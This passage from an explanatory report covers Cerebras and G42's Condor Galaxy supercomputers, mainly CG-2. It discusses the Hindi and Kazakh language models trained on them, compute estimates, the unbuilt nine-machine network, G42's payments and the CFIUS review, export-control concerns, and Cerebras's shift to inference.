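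The developers also added 25,600 Hindi tokens to Nanda's vocabulary. Nanda uses an average of 1.19 tokens per Hindi word, compared with 2.61 for Llama 3. This cuts the computation needed to process Hindi by more than half and lets the model take in longer texts.

Nanda-87B's results were mixed. On five translated multiple-choice tests, it averaged 44.48%, while the chat version of the Llama model it was built on averaged 47.96%. It beat that chat model on questions about Indian medicine, finance, farming and law, 47.12% to 42.59%. It was also well ahead in summarization, even on an outside dataset, but its lead on an outside translation test was very small, 35.80 BLEU to 35.51 for Google's Gemma 3.

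Singh and colleagues also had GPT-4o compare Nanda-87B with the same Llama chat model on 80 open-ended questions. In Hindi, Nanda won 57 and lost 12. In English, it won 2 and lost 67. The claim that Nanda keeps its English ability therefore holds for multiple-choice tests, where the two models score almost the same, but not for written answers.

Sherkala is an 8-billion-parameter adaptation of Llama 3.1. According to Inception's download page for the model, *Llama-3.1-Sherkala-8B-Chat*, training ran on 16 of CG-2's CS-2s. The developers enlarged the vocabulary by a quarter and trained on 45.3 billion tokens of Kazakh, English, Russian and Turkish. If they updated every parameter, training would have taken about five hours at the dense peak speed of 16 systems, or around half a day at 40% of peak.

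The chat version of Sherkala averaged 47.6% on 13 Kazakh tests, compared with 43.7% for KazLLM, an earlier Kazakh adaptation of the same Llama model. But instruction training lowered Sherkala's score on a test of knowledge about Kazakhstan and its school subjects from 51.6% to 41.4%.

### Models credited only to "Condor Galaxy"

News coverage and company announcements often leave out the machine's number. AIwire credited Nanda-10B only to Condor Galaxy. Outlook Business' *Abu Dhabi’s G42 Launches Largest Hindi Language AI Model, NANDA 87B* did the same for the larger Nanda, as did Cerebras' *Inception and MBZUAI launch SHERKALA transforming the LLM landscape for Kazakhstan* for Sherkala. All three models ran on CG-2, so other models credited only to Condor Galaxy may have used it too.

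The question of which Condor Galaxy machine was used matters most for an earlier Nanda model with 13 billion parameters. According to Middle East AI News' *MBZUAI open sources NANDA Hindi LLM*, it launched in September 2024 after training on 2.13 trillion tokens on Condor Galaxy. That would take about 1.7 × 10²³ operations, more than any other model discussed here except Jais 2 70B. The model could have been trained on CG-2, which Cerebras had already delivered, but CG-1 is equally plausible.

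Other well-known models were trained on CG-1 instead. *Jais and Jais-chat* (2023) describes the first Jais, whose final training used 16 of CG-1's CS-2s. The first Med42, a medical model from G42's health company M42, was also trained on CG-1. So were BTLM-3B-8K and Crystal-Coder-7B, two smaller models from 2023 whose developers named CG-1 as the hardware.

### How much of CG-2's time this explains

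The same six-operations rule gives a rough estimate of the training computation for each model whose documentation names CG-2. The table assumes that both Jais 2 models were trained on the same amount of text. The Nanda figures are upper limits, because training only some of the layers takes less computation.

| Work | Estimated operations | Time on 64 CS-2s at 40% of dense peak |
|---|---|---|
| Jais 2 70B | 9.2 × 10²³ | 56 days |
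| Jais 2 8B | 1.1 × 10²³ | 6 days |
| Nanda-87B | up to 6.8 × 10²² | up to 4 days |
| Nanda-10B | up to 7.8 × 10²¹ | up to 11 hours |
| Curriculum study, 200 small models | 6 × 10²¹ | 9 hours |
| Sherkala | 2.2 × 10²¹ | 3 hours |

These runs total about 67 days if CG-2 did all of the work on Jais 2, and about five days without Jais 2. Cerebras had delivered the machine by March 2024 and it was probably in use until at least that autumn, so even the higher total fills only a small part of the time available. Trial runs would add to it, but one test of a 2.7-billion-parameter model in the Jais 2 studies needed only about an hour of the full cluster. CG-2 must have spent most of its time idle or on work that nobody has publicly linked to it.

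### Who the users were

The known users are a small group with close ties to the owners. The first Nanda paper has 30 authors, of whom 13 were at MBZUAI, 12 at Inception and 5 at Cerebras. The same five Cerebras researchers also co-wrote the second Nanda paper and Sherkala's technical report, so Cerebras staff helped make the models as well as supplying the hardware.

The curriculum study is the only project that involved a fourth organization, the École Polytechnique in France, but four of its five authors were at MBZUAI, including two who were also at the École Polytechnique. Cerebras and G42 do not appear to have named any outside company that paid to train a model on CG-2.

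## The planned network of nine and who paid for it

Cerebras and G42 planned nine linked supercomputers but appear to have announced only three by number: CG-1, CG-2 and CG-3. G42 bought the computers, and Cerebras housed and ran them, at least at first. The rest of the plan seems to have lapsed as Cerebras moved into inference, although in 2026 G42 agreed to supply a machine to India under the Condor Galaxy name.

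### The July 2023 plan

Cerebras and G42 announced in July 2023 that they would build the first three machines in the United States and join them into one "distributed AI supercomputer" of 192 CS-2s. Six more would follow in 2024, some of them overseas, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras Systems debuts powerful Condor Galaxy supercomputer to rival Nvidia* (2023). At 64 CS-2s and 4 exaFLOPs per machine, the full network would have had 576 CS-2s and an advertised total of 36 exaFLOPs.

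Like CG-2's 4 exaFLOPs, that total includes operations on zeros that the hardware skips. The nine machines would have had a combined dense peak of about 4.3 exaFLOPs, equal to that of roughly 4,400 H100s. The whole network would therefore have trained ordinary models at about the speed advertised for one machine.

Linking the machines was supposed to let them train the same model together. In principle this only extends the data parallelism within each machine. The sites would exchange their summed gradients before each parameter update. If the exchange was fast, three sites could finish a long run in about a third of the time one would need.

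That condition is hard to meet. Neither company seems to have published the speed of the links between sites, but at 100 gigabits per second, sending the 140 gigabytes of gradients for a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 11 seconds. The arithmetic in an early training step of the larger Jais 2 model took only about seven seconds at peak speed. The companies would have needed much faster links, or a training method that exchanges gradients less often.

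There is no good evidence that any training run spanned two sites. Even the Jais 2 team, which used both CG-1 and CG-2, probably never ran one job across the two. The only hint of linked sites is in Constellation Research's *Cerebras Systems preps IPO*, which reports that Cerebras's largest cluster had more than 100 systems in September 2024. That cluster could have been two linked Condor Galaxy machines, but it could just as well have been in one building. In practice, "network" may have meant only that the companies could send separate jobs to whichever machine was free.

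### How CG-2 compares with the others

CG-2 is essentially a copy of CG-1, which runs at Colovore, a colocation facility in Santa Clara. CG-1 started at half its planned size in July 2023, and the companies announced its completion that November. CG-3, in Dallas, also has 64 systems, but they are CS-3s, so Cerebras advertises 8 exaFLOPs, twice the figure for CG-2. Both figures use the sparse count.

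| Machine | Location | Systems | Advertised speed | Last known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CG-1 | Santa Clara, California | 64 CS-2s | 4 exaFLOPs | Complete by November 2023 |
| CG-2 | Very likely Stockton, California | 64 CS-2s | 4 exaFLOPs | Delivered by March 2024 |
| CG-3 | Dallas, Texas | 64 CS-3s | 8 exaFLOPs | Due in mid-2024; site online by March 2025 |
| Condor Galaxy India | India | 64 CS-3s | 8 exaFLOPs | Commercial terms agreed in May 2026 |

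The switch to CS-3s ended the plan for a uniform machine of 192 CS-2s. It also meant Cerebras and G42 no longer needed nine machines to reach 36 exaFLOPs. The first three provided 16 exaFLOPs, so three more like CG-3 would have brought the total to 40.

### The Indian machine

The Indian project became public in February 2026 at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *G42, Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and Cerebras partner with* (2026) names the Indian partner as the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC), a government research organization. India will set the rules for the machine, and all data will stay in the country. Universities, startups, smaller companies and government ministries will be able to use it.

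In May 2026, G42 announced that it and the Indian government had "formalized" the framework and commercial terms for what it now called Condor Galaxy India. G42 and C-DAC will install, operate and maintain the machine. The announcement gave no price or completion date and described the machine as still to be built.

The Indian machine fits the original idea of overseas sites, about two years late, but G42 did not give it a Condor Galaxy number or mention a link to the American machines. A shared training run would also be awkward to reconcile with India's control over the system, because the gradients would have to cross the border and they are computed from Indian data, even though the data itself could stay in India.

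### What happened to CG-4 to CG-9

Cerebras and G42 do not appear to have announced a site, delivery or cancellation for any of the machines from CG-4 to CG-9. In March 2024, Cerebras's chief executive, Andrew Feldman, still spoke of "follow-on supercomputers" that would deliver tens of exaFLOPs together with CG-3. In 2026, Cerebras still described CG-3 as the machine that doubled the network's capacity, and G42 referred only to "several clusters" in the United States.

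G42 still placed another large hardware order in July 2024, and in March 2025 it and Cerebras were planning three more joint inference data centers. Some of the computers intended for CG-4 and later machines may have gone to those sites without the Condor Galaxy name, but no source seems to connect any particular site to one of those machines.

### Who owned and ran the machines

Cerebras disclosed in its 2024 filing that G42 ordered its first 64-system cluster in the third quarter of 2023, along with a multi-year contract for data center space and operation. G42 ordered two more clusters in the fourth quarter. Cerebras does not name the machines in its description of these orders, but the first is almost certainly CG-1. CG-2 is probably one of the other two, because Cerebras announced it and leased the Stockton space in the fourth quarter.

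If so, G42 owned CG-2's computers, while Cerebras rented the space on the barge and charged G42 for housing and running the machine. Cerebras had not operated a dedicated supercomputer for a partner before CG-1.

According to SiliconANGLE, G42 would use the machines for its own projects, and both companies would sell the spare capacity. Neither appears to have published how much of it they sold or how they split the income.

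The companies planned a different arrangement for later purchases. A May 2024 agreement allowed G42 to bring in other buyers, who would pay G42 to operate their clusters in buildings that G42 or its affiliates leased.

### What G42 paid and promised

No source gives a price for CG-2. SiliconANGLE reported that its twin, CG-1, was "said to have cost more than $100 million", but Cerebras recorded only $65.1 million of revenue from G42 in all of 2023. Both figures could be right if the higher one includes several years of space and operation, or if Cerebras recorded part of the sale later. The CG-1 figure is too uncertain to use as a price for CG-2.

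The larger commitments came in 2024:

| Date | G42's commitment | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Hardware and services, prepaid in May | At least $300 million |
| May 2024 | 22.9 million new Cerebras shares | $335 million |
| May 2024 | Systems, installation and support | About $1.43 billion |
| July 2024 | An order counting toward the $1.43 billion | $178.7 million |

The Next Platform's *Cerebras Needs Wall Street To Expand Beyond One Core Customer* links the April agreement to the Condor Galaxy rollout, so at least some of this money was probably meant for the later machines.

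G42 was supposed to prepay the whole $1.43 billion by the end of February 2025, but it probably did not. Cerebras' *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly financial report, shows that the company's cash fell from $582 million at the start of 2025 to $472 million at the end of March, and that customer deposits also fell. A payment of more than a billion dollars would likely be visible in those figures. The companies may have changed the schedule, or other buyers may have taken over part of the commitment, as the agreement allowed.

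### Two customers in Abu Dhabi

One of those buyers may have been MBZUAI. The prospectus that Cerebras (2026) published for its share offering shows a sudden change in who was paying:

| Year | Cerebras's revenue | G42's share | MBZUAI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $78.7 million | 83% | Not listed separately |
| 2024 | $290.3 million | 85% | Not listed separately |
| 2025 | $510.0 million | 24% | 62% |

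Cerebras's revenue from G42 fell from about $247 million in 2024 to $122 million in 2025, while MBZUAI accounted for about $316 million. Cerebras classifies G42 and MBZUAI as related parties, an accounting term for organizations with close ties of ownership or control. Together they still provided 86% of its revenue, so its dependence on Abu Dhabi had hardly changed, although on paper it relied much less on G42.

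Cerebras's revenue from G42 and MBZUAI in 2024 and 2025 was about $685 million. Even if all of MBZUAI's purchases counted toward G42's commitment, the total would be less than half of the $1.43 billion G42 committed. Some of the remainder could be orders that Cerebras had not yet delivered.

### The national-security review

G42 had bought about 1% of Cerebras for $40 million in 2021. The $335 million share purchase would have given G42 a much larger stake, along with an option to buy more shares at a 17.5% discount if it placed large enough orders. The purchase needed approval from regulators and went to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which reviews foreign investments for risks to national security.

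TensorFeed reports that the delay forced Cerebras to postpone its first attempt to go public in October 2024. The companies then changed the deal so that G42 would receive only non-voting shares, and argued that it no longer needed a review. This had resolved the matter by the end of March 2025, according to Best of AI's *Nvidia challenger Cerebras says it's leaped Mid-East funding hurdle* (2025), a summary of reporting by The Register. Feldman thanked the US president and the leadership of G42 and the UAE in a post quoted by EnterpriseAM.

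The committee does not seem to have publicly found that G42 was a safe investor. Non-voting shares addressed G42's possible influence over Cerebras, but not what G42 could do with the computers it bought.

G42 probably never bought the shares. Cerebras had promised to sell them at a fixed price of $14.66, which became more expensive for Cerebras as its value rose. Cerebras recorded a $401 million loss on the promise in 2024, then a $363 million gain in 2025. Futurum Group's *Cerebras S-1 Teardown* attributes the gain to ending the contract related to G42. By December 2025, G42 was no longer listed as an investor.

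Cerebras withdrew its first share offering in October 2025, days after raising $1.1 billion privately, as Bloomberg Law's *AI Computing, Chip Startup Cerebras Withdraws IPO Registration* (2025) reported. The company filed again in April 2026 and went public in May.

### Did it matter that the machines were in the United States?

Critics in Washington worried that companies in the Gulf could pass American AI technology to China, which cannot buy the most advanced chips directly. TensorFeed reports that G42's past ties to China added to the concern. Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, also owned part of G42, though the other owners included Microsoft and the American investment firm Silver Lake.

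In reply, the companies emphasized the systems' location. When they announced CG-1, they stressed that Cerebras operated it "under U.S. laws", which they said would keep it from being used by "adversary states". Cerebras' *Risk Factors*, from its 2024 filing, states that every system G42 had bought or ordered was or would be in the United States, so none needed an export license. Cerebras had obtained a license to send CS-2s to G42 in the UAE, but had not used it for any of these orders.

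Location clearly mattered to the companies. In October 2023, the month before they announced CG-2, the US government extended its licensing requirements for advanced chips to countries including the UAE. Building the machine in California avoided that process. It also made the hardware much harder to divert, and let Cerebras see who was using it and cut off their access.

But keeping the chips in the United States did little to limit what a foreign customer could learn or build with them. MBZUAI's researchers in Abu Dhabi could train a model in California and download the result. US officials recognized this gap, and in January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers and report some large training runs. The CFIUS review concerned G42's stake in Cerebras, which raised the same questions wherever the machines were.

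Press coverage has sometimes misstated the location. The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 and MBZUAI join US firm Cerebras to build India* (2026) describes the supercomputer the companies launched in 2023 as being in the UAE, but CG-1 is in California.

### From nine training machines to 750 megawatts of inference

Cerebras launched its inference cloud in August 2024, about five months after it counted CG-2 as delivered. Cloud and other services brought in $82.8 million in the first quarter of 2026, or 43% of total revenue, up from 30% a year earlier. Not all of that came from inference, but Cerebras now presents fast inference as its main business.

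Inference removes much of the reason for linking sites. Each WSE-3 has 44 gigabytes of memory, so four CS-3s could hold a whole 70-billion-parameter model. A cluster of 64 could run 16 separate copies, each answering different users without exchanging gradients with the others. Spreading these copies among ordinary data centers near the users makes more sense than joining distant sites into one machine.

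In January 2026, Cerebras announced that OpenAI would deploy 750 MW of Cerebras computing capacity in a deal worth more than $20 billion. OpenAI can expand this to 2 GW by 2030, according to Futurum Group. The initial 750 MW is 300 times the 2.5 MW of the Stockton machine. At that size, all nine planned machines would have needed 22.5 MW.

Neither company has publicly attributed the missing machines to the shift to inference, which came too late to explain the missed original deadline of 2024. Export rules, the security review and the change to CS-3s may all have contributed. The OpenAI agreement makes a revival of the original plan unlikely, because it gives Cerebras a strong reason to put OpenAI's orders ahead of new training clusters. Cerebras has to deliver capacity on a fixed schedule, and OpenAI can end some or all of the agreement if Cerebras falls behind.
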